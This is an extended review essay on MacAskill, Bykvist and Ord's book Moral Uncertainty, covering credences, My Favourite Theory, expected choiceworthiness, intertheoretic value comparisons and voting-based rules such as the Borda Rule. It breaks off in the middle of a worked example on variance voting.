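# Moral Uncertainty by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord (2020)

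## What the book asks, and whether the question has an answer

*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, is about how to act when you do not know which moral view is correct. In its opening example, Alice can spend £20 on eating out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, she may not know whether she has to give it away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. She has to decide what to do with the £20 while she is still unsure.

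Most of the book began as MacAskill's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014). Bykvist and John Broome supervised the thesis, which owes a good deal to unpublished work by Ord. Chapter 2 also draws on a paper by MacAskill and Ord, and chapter 4 on one they wrote with Owen Cotton-Barratt. Chapter 7, which comes from two papers by Bykvist and Jonas Olson, is about whether people who deny that moral judgements are beliefs can make sense of moral uncertainty. In the thesis, MacAskill chose to explore the idea that there are norms for moral uncertainty rather than defend it at length. The book's first chapter contains that defence and draws partly on earlier papers by Bykvist.

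MacAskill and colleagues describe their book as only the second modern one on the subject. The first was Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* dates sustained attention to the problem from then. But Catholic theologians had already argued over a closely related question in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists held that you must avoid any act that has even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits were more lenient.

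MacAskill and colleagues think that even thoughtful people can't be almost sure of one moral view. If they could, there would be little here to study. Ethics is hard, and a mistake about a single consideration can overturn a whole position. Equally informed and reflective people disagree. People are also overconfident. In psychological studies, subjects who call themselves 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. These studies apply to ethics only by analogy, since nobody can check moral opinions against an answer key. But disagreement alone provides most of the support the argument needs, because it only requires you to give some real weight to views other than your favourite.

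### Terms and scales

A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Alice might have credence 0.4 that she must give the money away and 0.6 that she may keep it. An option's *choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral theory. On a demanding theory, the bed nets are far more choiceworthy than the meal. *Moral Uncertainty* calls an option *appropriate* if a rational and morally conscientious person would choose it, given her options and credences. An appropriate option can still be wrong according to the true theory.

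Moral theories differ in how much information they give about acts. An *ordinal* theory gives only their order. It might rank keeping a promise first, breaking it with a warning second, and breaking it without one third. Scoring these acts 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1 would convey the same information, because the order is the same. An *interval-scale* theory also gives the relative size of the gaps. If it scores the acts 30, 20 and 0, the drop from second to third is twice the drop from first to second. Multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant preserves this ratio. For example, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit turns the scores into 86, 68 and 32, and the second drop is still twice the first.

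Comparing gaps *between* theories can be difficult. If two versions of utilitarianism agree about human welfare and differ only over whether animals count, a unit of human welfare looks like a natural common measure. Elizabeth Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) gives a harder case, in which a utilitarian thinks you must push one person in front of a train to save five, and a Kantian thinks you must not. Is letting the five die as bad on the utilitarian's view as killing the one is on the Kantian's? This question may not have an answer.

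*Moral Uncertainty* proposes to "divide and conquer", arguing that the right rule for deciding depends on which comparisons the moral theories allow. It calls this the information-sensitive approach and works through three situations in depth.

| What the theories provide | Rule |
|---|---|
| Interval scales, with gaps comparable between theories | Maximise expected choiceworthiness: average each option's choiceworthiness, weighted by credence, and take the highest |
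| Interval scales, with gaps not comparable between theories | Variance voting: rescale the theories to have equal variance, then average in the same way |
| Rankings only, not comparable between theories | The Borda Rule, a scoring method from the theory of voting |

Averaging is the default, and the other two rules apply when the average is not well defined. Other combinations exist, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say they leave most of them out to keep the task manageable.

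### The case that there is nothing to answer

All of this effort is wasted if your moral credences don't affect what you ought to do. Harman thinks they usually don't, and so does Brian Weatherson in *Running Risks Morally* (2014). They think what you ought to do depends on the true moral theory and on your beliefs about ordinary facts.

Weatherson compares two cases. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for a bottle that probably holds syrup but might hold arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She prefers steak and has concluded, after some study, that eating it is permissible, but she isn't certain. Weatherson thinks it would be wrong for Carla to use the bottle, but that if eating meat is in fact permissible, Martha does nothing wrong by ordering the steak and isn't even being reckless. He admits that this view isn't particularly intuitive.

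Weatherson's argument for it is about motive. Martha has already decided that the cow's interests do not outweigh her dinner, so only a wish to avoid wrongdoing as such, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be, could move her to choose the tofu. Following Michael Smith, Weatherson calls that wish a fetish. In his view, good people care about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children, and someone who pulls a child from a river does it for the child. One of his examples makes the point better than Martha's case. The dean of a medical school and his ethics committee agree about every effect of a plan, and that it violates Kant's categorical imperative, the principle Kant put at the root of all duty. They disagree only about whether wrongness consists in violating that principle. Four of the ten members are convinced Kantians. Weatherson thinks this shouldn't matter at all to whether the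 dean changes course, and here intuition at least partly supports him.

Harman argues from blame. Max works for a Mafia family and is sincerely certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances depend on it. If what you ought to do depends on your moral credences, Max does what he ought, and Harman argues that he is then blameless. He plainly isn't, so she rejects the premise. Her second case doesn't involve certainty. A father has taught his son to drive and promised to teach the boy's twin sister. Lately he has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching women to drive is a grave wrong, and he gives this a credence of 10%. If the alleged wrong is grave enough, a theory that weighs moral risk will imply that he ought to break the promise, even though his daughter would be right to resent it.

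The last objection is that this leads to a regress. If you should take account of doubt about morality, you should presumably also take account of doubt about how to do so. Weatherson gives an example with credences of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in three theories, X, Y and Z, where a score below zero means an act is impermissible.

| Act | X (0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
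|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(Weatherson prints −2 for the last figure. The sum is −1, but the order is the same either way.) Lockhart advises doing what is most probably permissible, which is B. Andrew Sepielli advises choosing the option with the highest expected value, which is D. An agent torn between the two might choose C, to avoid whatever either adviser ranks last. Anyone who judges whether that was a good way to choose applies a standard that the agent may sincerely reject. Since every theorist ends up imposing a standard from outside, Weatherson would prefer one about what is valuable in the world to a technical rule for resolving doubt.

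### How good the replies are

MacAskill and colleagues begin with a case in which Jane can have foie gras or vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare most likely has no moral value, but finds it plausible that it does. The risotto is better on one of these views and worse on neither, so it *dominates* the foie gras. Surely there is some sense in which she should order it. Jane's case is simpler than Martha's because Jane gives up nothing, but it also proves less. It supports the claim that moral credences can matter, but doesn't show how to weigh a small chance of a great wrong against a large chance of a slight one.

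Moral Uncertainty gives the example of Susan, a doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole vial would bring her to 50 units of welfare, while giving it to Charlotte would bring her to 100. Splitting it would bring each of them to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. If it counts for nothing, treating Anne scores 50, splitting the drug 49 and treating Charlotte 0. If it counts fully, the scores are 50, 98 and 100. Splitting the drug is slightly worse than the best option on either view, so it is certain to be wrong, but it still looks like the only choice that isn't reckless.

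If "ought" had only one sense, Susan could not conclude that she ought to split the drug without contradicting both of the theories she takes seriously. Yet the conclusion gives her no reason to doubt either theory, so it must use "ought" in a different sense. The book explains this sense as what it would be rational for someone to do, given their credences, if they preferred right to wrong and minded serious wrongs more than minor ones. This applies even to people who don't care about morality, just as a shopkeeper who gives correct change for selfish reasons still does what an honest one would do. The account makes the question clear and relies only on ordinary decision theory. An externalist can still reject the intuition about Susan, but an argument by Abelard Podgorski, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is harder to dismiss. He argues that when an agent's moral and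 factual beliefs are not independent of each other, ignoring the moral ones will sometimes lead her to an act that is certain to be morally worse than another she could have chosen.

The best of the replies is the one to the fetishism charge. You can care about a child and also care whether you are acting rightly, and a person who cared only about the child would have no motive to change if she discovered that she had been wrong about what matters. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, goes further and denies that Martha needs a concern for rightness. If she has some credence that the cow's suffering matters, then the suffering itself can motivate her, only less strongly than if she were sure. Weatherson also allows that the risk of doing something cowardly, or of free-riding, can properly count against an act, though he adds that a small risk of a small vice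 is a weak reason. This already weighs moral considerations by probability and gravity. The objection still holds only in the case of the dean and his Kantians, where everyone knows all the features of the act and is unsure only about the theory of wrongness.

Neither side clearly wins the dispute over Weatherson's supporting analogy with self-interest. In his example, Bob knows he won't enjoy the art in a gallery, gives a little credence to the view that appreciating beauty is part of a good life, and walks home instead of going in. Weatherson finds this perfectly rational. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the visit would take up Bob's time, and they change the case so that he can choose between two equally long routes home, one of which passes great buildings. They say he should take that one. Readers who disagreed about Martha will probably disagree about this too. A better example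 is their Rebecca, who can't decide whether pleasure or self-realization makes a life go well, and who can have nearly all of both by giving up one cocktail and one morning of contemplation.

The book's reply about blame is only partial. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree that certainty alone excuses nobody. They think Susan has an excuse because she did her best to find out what was right, and an agent who has done that "has done all we can expect from her". This does not cover the version of Max whom Harman describes as having thought about morality as much as most people do and taken the arguments against him seriously. She insists that he is still to blame for the killings. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, would tie the norm to how probable moral claims are on the evidence, rather than to what the agent believes. Harman answers a similar proposal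 by arguing that if testimony can justify false moral beliefs, then Max's upbringing may have justified his.

A simpler response is to accept the book's account of "ought". If "appropriate" describes only what a conscientious person with Max's credences would rationally do, it implies nothing about whether Max deserves blame. Harman anticipates this response and objects that it makes the norm true but uninteresting, like the observation that someone who listened only to a crank would believe the earth is 6,000 years old. This objection seems too hasty. Nora, in Harman's example, has access to the scientific consensus and would have to ignore it. Alice isn't ignoring anything, because she has no better source to consult than her own credences.

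The book's answer to the regress is its least complete. MacAskill and colleagues correctly point out that being able to doubt at any given level does not mean being able to doubt at every level at once, and that human minds cannot come close to considering infinitely many levels. They then sketch a procedure. An agent who is certain of a moral theory should follow it. An agent who is uncertain about moral theories but certain of the rule for handling that uncertainty should follow the rule, and so on up to the first level at which the agent has no doubt. In a footnote they admit that this procedure gives no answer to an agent who is uncertain "all the way up", and that it never lets anyone act on a theory without being fully certain of it.

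The second admission is the more damaging. Agents uncertain at every level may not exist, but anyone who has read Lockhart and Sepielli is uncertain at the second. The recipe sends such a reader to a third level, and it stops there mainly if she has never thought about that level, since not having considered a rule counts as not being uncertain about it. *Moral Uncertainty* also grants Weatherson's premise that every theory binds people who reject it. It replies that this is a problem for anyone who believes in rational choice, which is fair, but the reply doesn't show why the binding standard should sit at the second level rather than the first, so that part of the argument has to rest on the cases of Jane and Susan.

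Later work has made some progress on this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sepielli argued in 2014 that it can be more rational to account for more of your doubts, even if you can never account for all of them. Philip Trammell showed in 2021 that, under moderately strong assumptions, the rival rules converge on the same ranking of the options at higher levels of uncertainty, so an agent can be sure which act is best while still unsure which rule is right.

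## Weighing moral theories or following the likeliest one

The simplest rule for acting under moral uncertainty is to follow the theory in which you have the most credence. This rule is called My Favourite Theory, and many people already live by something like it. Johan Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly.

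Edward Gracely (1996) defends the rule in *On the Noncomparability of Judgments Made by Different Ethical Theories*. He argues that ethical theories involve such different pictures of the moral world that comparing the strength of their verdicts is "intrinsically invalid". Suppose the theory you find likeliest mildly favours an act and a less likely one strongly condemns it. Gracely thinks it would be confused to reject the act out of caution, because that relies on such a comparison. In his view, you should act on the most defensible theory.

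Gustafsson gives an example in which your credences in two theories are 0.6 and 0.4. One act scores 5 on the likelier theory and 1 on the other, while the alternative scores 4 on both. The weighted averages are 3.4 and 4, so averaging favours the alternative, whereas My Favourite Theory favours the first act. But an interval scale has no fixed unit, so dividing all the second theory's scores by ten doesn't change the theory. It does change the averages, to 3.04 and 2.56, and averaging then favours the first act. Anyone who says that more is at stake on the less likely theory is assuming a way to convert between the two scales, which moral theories typically don't provide.

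My Favourite Theory doesn't need an exchange rate. When Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014, they also thought it was immune to value pumps, sequences of choices that each look acceptable but together leave you worse off than when you started. Gustafsson has since given up the rule.

### How many theories are there?

MacAskill and colleagues begin with two faults that the rule's defenders can repair. If John is split evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life one, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday, following one of his two favourite theories each time. And when your favourite theory permits two acts, the rule treats them as equally good even if one of them is wrong on another theory you take seriously. Gustafsson and Torpman fix the first fault by barring John from following whichever of the tied theories he violated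 most recently. They fix the second by using your next favourite theory to choose between acts when your favourite ranks them equally.

MacAskill and colleagues think following the likeliest theory has a fatal flaw: its verdict can depend on how you count theories. Suppose you have credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a view that forbids killing one person to save ten. Your favourite theory requires you to kill. Then you learn that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms, which agree about this case, and you split your 0.6 credence equally between them. The view that forbids killing is now your favourite, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each form of utilitarianism, so you must not kill, even though you are exactly as confident as before that killing is right.

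Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories count as one if you are certain that you will never face a choice on which they disagree. This rule is precise, but it divides theories very finely. For example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, spread unequally, and a slightly smaller one, spread equally. She is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. She doesn't know exactly how much more, and the answer would make a difference in a few rare choices she might face, so the rule counts each version of the view as a separate theory. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions and 2% in utilitarianism. All 98 versions favour the equal distribution, but utilitarianism is still her favourite theory, so she must choose the unequal one, which she is 98% sure is wrong.

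Gustafsson replies that if the objection is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on a rule that is itself vulnerable to value pumps. If the objection is instead that the 98 versions obviously belong together, he argues, then there is a natural way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. He adds that arbitrariness is a defect in a theory, so a bias against views with an arbitrary weighting may be justified.

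It is hard to see how the grouping would work, because any group loose enough to hold all 98 versions will contain theories that disagree about some acts, and "follow your favourite" can't resolve disagreements within the favourite group. Gustafsson has suggested, following Christian Tarsney, that you could group theories whose scales are comparable and average within the likeliest group. That gives up much of the rule's simplicity and relies on the comparisons the rule was meant to avoid. MacAskill and colleagues add that if the versions of prioritarianism aren't comparable with each other, Tracy still has her original problem. The point about arbitrariness doesn't help either, because Tracy's credences should already reflect it.

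A better fix is My Favourite Option, the rule that you should choose the act most likely to be permissible, rather than follow the likeliest theory. Dividing a theory in two doesn't change that probability, and Tracy gets the answer she expects, by 98% to 2%. But the rule ignores how wrong an act would be, so it treats a slight wrong and an atrocity alike. It therefore fails in the case of Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine for a human and a chimpanzee. Splitting the vial is certain to be slightly wrong, so it has no chance of being permissible. My Favourite Option and My Favourite Theory both rule it out and allow Susan to give the whole vial to either patient, at a 50% risk of a grave wrong.

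### Taking the average

The book's own rule, maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC), takes account of both probability and stakes. For an option A and theories T₁, T₂ and so on,

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

where C(T₁) is your credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. You should choose an option for which the total is highest. Susan's case comes out like this:

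| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Anne, the human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Treat Charlotte, the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug scores far higher than the other two options when Susan's credence is evenly split. More generally, if her credence that chimpanzee welfare counts fully is p, the three options score 50, 49 + 49p and 100p, so splitting is best for any p between about 2% and 96%. MacAskill and colleagues use the case against Jacob Ross, who frames the problem as deciding which ethical theories to accept. Susan should accept neither of hers, since following either would mean giving the whole vial to one patient.

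The case shows that stakes matter, but many rules besides averaging take stakes into account. MacAskill and colleagues defend averaging in particular by arguing that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Nobody thinks we need different decision rules for necessary and contingent propositions, or for propositions about biology and all others, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral propositions.

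You can reasonably be unsure which moral theory is true even if moral truths are necessary and a false theory has no real chance of being true. The same goes for mathematical truths, which are also necessary. Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7. If you haven't worked it out, your credence should be 0.1 and the bet is worth 10 cents to you, even though the digit is in fact a 9. Standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so it can't represent this kind of ignorance. MacAskill and colleagues reasonably leave that problem unsolved, because it arises for anyone who is unsure of a mathematical fact.

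MacAskill and colleagues' best example is a diner who is certain that she must not eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If only factual doubt should affect her choice, she may have to work hard to find out which kind of doubt she has before she orders. They call this bizarre. Readers who agreed with Weatherson that Martha may order her steak will say that the source of the doubt does matter, but they still need to explain what this diner should do.

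Someone can treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike without taking a plain average. On Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a rational agent can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, and MacAskill and colleagues say that if this is right for ordinary risk, it is right for moral risk too. If Susan is cautious enough to count a chance p of the better outcome as only p², splitting the drug scores 49 + 0.25 × 49 = 61.25, treating Anne 50 and treating Charlotte 25, so splitting still wins. However, a risk-weighted rule requires more information than averaging. Averaging uses only the gaps between options, so adding 1,000 to every score on one theory doesn't change the ranking. Applying a risk-weighted rule also requires identifying the worst outcome, which means comparing *levels* of choiceworthiness between theories, and the book mostly leaves such comparisons aside.

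Besides the objection that MEC demands too much, MacAskill and colleagues answer one about supererogation, or going beyond the call of duty. If only choiceworthiness counts, it seems that no act can be better than duty requires. They reply that on most accounts, an act is supererogatory because of something extra, such as being praiseworthy, which doesn't change its choiceworthiness. On another kind of account, you can have more reason to do one permissible act than another. They don't find this view especially plausible, and they advise anyone who holds it to assign higher choiceworthiness to the act they have more reason to do.

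### Whether the scales can be compared

Susan's two theories share a unit, since both value human welfare equally. Sceptics about intertheoretic comparisons think this rarely or never happens. John Broome's example is average and total utilitarianism. If you treat one unit of average welfare as equal to one unit of total welfare, the average view has almost no influence on most choices, and any other rate looks arbitrary. Sceptics also argue more generally that gambles fix the ratios of gaps in value within each theory but leave its unit arbitrary. For example, if B for certain is as good as a 50:50 gamble between A and C, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. Jennifer Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, likens averaging across incomparable scales to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

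MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases show only that some comparisons fail. Others look easy, as with the two utilitarians who disagree only about animals. We also understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. A sceptic could answer that only the ranking has changed, and that Laura now ranks stealing below lying, for example. MacAskill and colleagues respond that rank alone couldn't explain why it seems right to weigh a possible grave wrong against a slight benefit, though a sceptic may reject that intuition too.

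MacAskill and colleagues are less worried than the sceptics about one theory swamping another. If total utilitarianism and a version that counts only people who already exist value those people equally, the total view will decide almost every choice that affects the distant future. About 7 billion people existed when the book was written, while the expected number of future people is at least in the tens of trillions. MacAskill and colleagues accept this result. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would have dominated any calculation of whether to go ahead, but nobody would have concluded from this that destroying the planet was less bad than they had thought.

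*Structural* accounts avoid swamping by matching theories on some formal feature, such as the range or variance of their scores. Lockhart gives every theory's best available option one shared score and every theory's worst another. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), reports a serious flaw that Sepielli found in this proposal. Because the exchange rate between theories changes with the options available, an agent can knowingly follow a course of action that is worse than another on every theory she takes seriously.

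The book's objections apply to structural accounts in general. Its five arguments all describe someone whose beliefs seem reasonable but conflict with such an account:

- One utilitarian theory counts only humans, and another counts an animal as half a human. A world of 100 humans scores 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves the first score at 100 and raises the second to 500. If we match the ranges, the 100 humans fall to 20 on the second theory, as if caring about animals made people matter less.
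- Meursault gradually becomes a nihilist. He stops believing in the value of art, then in reasons to care about other people, and finally in the value of his own happiness. He thinks that less and less is at stake. A structural account inflates whatever he still values after each loss, and the stakes vanish only at the last step.
- Abel isn't sure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but he knows how they would trade off if both did. He uses that rate to compare the theory that only pleasure matters with the theory that only achievement does. A structural account sets its own rate and disregards his.
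- Beth, by contrast, is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both had value. A structural account still gives her an exact rate between the two single-value theories.
- Sophie starts out believing that everyone's welfare matters and that her relationships make the welfare of family and friends matter more. Then she comes to think that everybody counts equally. Either those relationships never added any value, or she stands in a similar relationship to all of humanity. The resulting theories rank every act identically, but more is at stake on the second. Structural accounts can't distinguish them.

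MacAskill and colleagues call Sophie's second theory an *amplified* version of her first. It might be fitting for her to feel disappointed if she adopts the first and newly connected to strangers if she adopts the second. The theories also differ about why it is good to save a life, and the second has more influence when she weighs it against a rival. A sceptic can say that the difference exists only relative to Sophie's old view, and her feelings don't rule that out. But the argument works against a structural account as long as Sophie isn't making a mistake, and she doesn't seem to be. The examples of Abel and Meursault are at least as persuasive, because they require no special theory of what amplification is.

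### Shared judgements

Ross and Sepielli both suggested that we might be able to compare theories through something they agree on. In Sepielli's version, if two theories agree about the *ratio* of the gaps between three options, you can treat the gaps themselves as equal.

This fails for utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Suppose a utilitarian measures the value of a life by its length in years, and a prioritarian by the square root of its length. Annie and Betty are both 16 and will each live another nine years if you save them. On either theory, saving Betty adds as much value as saving Annie, so the theories agree about the ratio. If both are 64 instead, the theories still agree about the ratio, but the exchange rate between their units of value is different.

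| Life extended | Utilitarian gain | Prioritarian gain | Utilitarian units per prioritarian unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 16 to 25 years | 9 | √25 − √16 = 1 | 9 |
| From 64 to 73 years | 9 | √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 | about 17 |

A prioritarian unit can't be worth both 9 and 17 utilitarian units (the book gets 18 instead of 17 because it rounds the second prioritarian gain to 0.5). Sepielli has withdrawn the proposal.

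Tarsney looks for content that the theories share, rather than shared ratios. In his example, Clara is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. If her credence that only pleasure counts is p, she can score an option as its pleasure plus (1 − p) times its beauty, with beauty converted into units of pleasure at the rate set by the theory that values both. MacAskill and colleagues object that shared content can also give inconsistent rates. Suppose that one theory values a unit of pleasure the same as a unit of knowledge, another values a unit of knowledge the same as a unit of beauty, and a third values a unit of beauty the same as two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value on every theory that includes it, one unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure, which is a contradiction.

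Tarsney answers that a good keeps its value from theory to theory unless the agent has some belief that explains the change. MacAskill and colleagues say this begs the question, since a sceptic denies that anyone needs such beliefs. Their objection is fair against a complete theory of comparisons, but Tarsney claims only that comparisons are sometimes possible, and he stipulates that Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure. Abel, an example in the book, compares theories in much the same way, and a footnote credits Tarsney with defending the idea.

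### A common scale

MacAskill and colleagues also reject two ways of deriving a common scale from something else. Ross would infer the stakes from what it is appropriate to do under uncertainty. They think this gets the order of explanation backwards. If Kate should give to charity when she is 20% confident that she has a strong duty to, that is *because* the stakes are high. Sepielli suggests using degrees of blame. The best version of his proposal measures how much blame is fitting, but it doesn't explain where the numerical degrees come from.

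Their own account is based on a debate about physical quantities. Comparativists think the basic facts about mass are relations, such as one object being heavier than another. Absolutists think each object has a mass of its own, and that the relations follow from this. Only absolutists can make sense of a world just like ours except that everything has twice the mass. In Brent Mundy's version of absolutism, masses are abstract properties that exist whether or not any object has them.

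MacAskill and colleagues propose that degrees of choiceworthiness are absolute, as masses are on the absolutist view of mass. Saving a stranger would have one degree of choiceworthiness if the first of Sophie's theories were true and a higher degree if the second were. The comparison is true because both degrees belong to one scale. An amplified theory is like the world in which every mass is doubled. A drawback is that the account requires belief in abstract moral properties, though they think anyone who already believes in moral facts should find this easy to accept. They concede that the account applies only if absolutism about choiceworthiness is correct, and that theories tied to a comparativist view may not be comparable with the rest.

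MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord treat separately the question of how we could know that a comparison is true, and they call their answer deflationary. Every theory comes in infinitely many amplifications, and you decide how to divide your credence among them by the ordinary methods of ethics, such as intuition, argument and a preference for changing your beliefs as little as possible. For example, Sophie should favour the version with lower stakes if she came to value everyone equally because that theory is simpler, but the version with higher stakes if she did so because it seemed arbitrary which people she was close to.

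This is sensible advice for Sophie, but it is much less help to someone torn between unrelated theories. In Harman's case, a utilitarian would push one person in front of a train to save five, and a Kantian would not. If the unit is the value of one life on the utilitarian theory, pushing gains 4 units on that theory and loses some number k on the Kantian one. Someone with equal credence in both should push if k is below 4 and refrain if it is above 4. Each value of k corresponds to a version of Kantianism, and a common scale doesn't determine which versions are plausible. Tarsney asks of a similar case why the threshold for killing one person should be seven lives saved rather than six or twelve. Gustafsson compares theories to currencies, which can have exchange rates without a world currency. He thinks the problem is whether any rate between theories is non-arbitrary, and a common scale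 alone doesn't solve that.

A further difficulty arises if you spread your credence over several values of k, because MEC depends on their average. If you have credence 0.999 that k is 2 and 0.001 that it is a million, the average is about 1,002, and under MEC you must not push. MacAskill and colleagues say that you should have much less credence in a version of prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life is worth a million times what it is worth under utilitarianism than in one on which it is worth about the same. But the extreme version will still dominate the average unless your credence in it is well below one in a million, and intuition is a poor guide to credences that small.

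Ron Aboodi (2022) raises a related problem in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr. Carr proposes averaging over hypotheses about how choiceworthy an act is, without assigning those hypotheses to theories. Aboodi argues that this still requires us to justify one distribution of credence over another, though he thinks the method can be made to work. Using a common scale also requires such a justification. Carr is optimistic that some solution will succeed, but notes that none has become standard.

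The book's account gives clear advice mainly when the agent already has a belief about what her theories have in common. Sophie has such a belief, and so do the two utilitarians who disagree about animals. Tarsney's method uses the same belief without requiring abstract properties.

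## Deciding when moral theories cannot be compared

Averaging over moral theories requires a common scale, and several philosophers have thought the whole project fails without one. James Hudson wrote in 1989 that hedging between theories would be "quite impossible", and Gracely concluded that you can only follow the most likely theory. MacAskill and colleagues report that John Broome called the problem "devastating" and Derek Parfit called it "fatal".

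MacAskill and colleagues reply that these critics expect one rule to cover every case. A group can decide by voting even if nobody can compare the strength of its members' preferences. The book therefore treats each moral theory as a voter and weights its vote by your credence in it.

### When theories only rank options

Kant's theory may be purely ordinal. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues don't think it makes sense to ask which of these gaps is larger.

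Suppose Julia, a judge, is very confident that a murder suspect is innocent. If she acquits him today, a crowd outside will riot and several people will die. If she calls a retrial, another court will acquit him later, when a riot is much less likely. In this table, an option scores one point under each theory for every option ranked below it, and the last column weights the points by Julia's credences in the theories.

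| Verdict | Utilitarianism (35%) | Common-sense morality (34%) | Deontological theory (31%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Retrial | 1 | 2 | 1 | 134 |
| Innocent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 |

Under My Favourite Theory, Julia convicts, even though she is 65% sure that this is the worst thing she could do. The Borda Rule favours the retrial, which she is certain is at least second best. (The full Borda Score also subtracts a point for every option the theory ranks higher, which matters only when there are ties.)

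Many voting theorists prefer Condorcet methods, which choose any option that beats each of the others head to head. These methods also select the retrial, which beats a guilty verdict by 65 to 35 and an acquittal by 69 to 31. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because increasing one's credence in a moral view can change the choice to an option that is worse according to that view. In their example, Jane, a military commander, has four ways to get aid through enemy territory and some credence in each of five moral views. One Condorcet method, Simpson–Kramer, picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which at first is arming her soldiers heavily. New arguments then raise Jane's credence in the strictest view from 1/16 to 1/4, and the method picks bombing a munitions factory, which ranks below arming her soldiers on that view. Hervé Moulin proved that all Condorcet methods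 have this flaw. The Borda Rule does better here, since its choice changes from bombing a hospital, which ranks last on the strictest view, to arming the soldiers, which ranks second.

Rules that award fixed points for each position in a ranking avoid the flaw. To single out the Borda Rule, MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called Cancellation, under which all the options are equally appropriate if, for every pair, you think each option is equally likely to be the better one. H. P. Young proved in 1974 that the Borda Rule is the only one of these rules that satisfies it. For example, suppose you are evenly split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and that first place earns 2 points, the middle *s* and last place 0. A and C average 1 point each, and B averages *s*. Cancellation requires a tie, so *s* must be 1, which makes the steps between places equal, as they are in the Borda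 Rule.

Someone cautious might prefer B in that case, because it is never the worst option. MacAskill and colleagues answer that if you should be neutral about risk when you can average, you should be neutral about it here too. But neutrality about risk is a view about how to weigh gaps in choiceworthiness, and these theories only rank options. Tarsney objects that the Borda Rule in effect turns ordinal theories into cardinal ones. MacAskill and colleagues deny that Borda Scores measure choiceworthiness, but Julia's decision is still the one she would reach if the gaps were equal.

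Tarsney would instead use a Condorcet method called the uncovered set. Roughly, it rules out an option only if another beats it head to head and also does at least as well against everything else. He argues that this mostly avoids the book's objection to Condorcet methods. But it can leave a lot undecided. In another of the book's cases, Jason must hire one of three applicants. He has credence 0.3 in a view that ranks them A > B > C, 0.3 in one that ranks them B > C > A, and 0.4 in one that ranks them C > A > B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so Tarsney's rule allows Jason to hire any of them. The Borda Rule picks C, by 110 points to 100 for A and 90 for B, which seems right because C comes first on the likeliest of three otherwise symmetrical rankings.

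Rosenqvist (2024), in a review of *Moral Uncertainty*, asks why we should accommodate ordinal theories. If you believed only that humans and animals should sometimes be treated differently, depending on the context, nobody would expect a decision rule to use that belief. You would have to make it more precise or ignore it. Rosenqvist suggests that we could also require ordinal theories to be revised until we can average over them, which would keep the account simpler. But Julia's theories already rank every verdict she could give. Adding made-up gaps between the verdicts would give her different theories, in which she may have no credence.

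### Equal say

When theories do have meaningful gaps, the Borda Rule ignores them. In this example from the book, you have credence 0.5 in each of two theories:

| Option | First theory | Second theory | Average of raw scores | Average after dividing by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1.11 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 2.00 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 1.11 |

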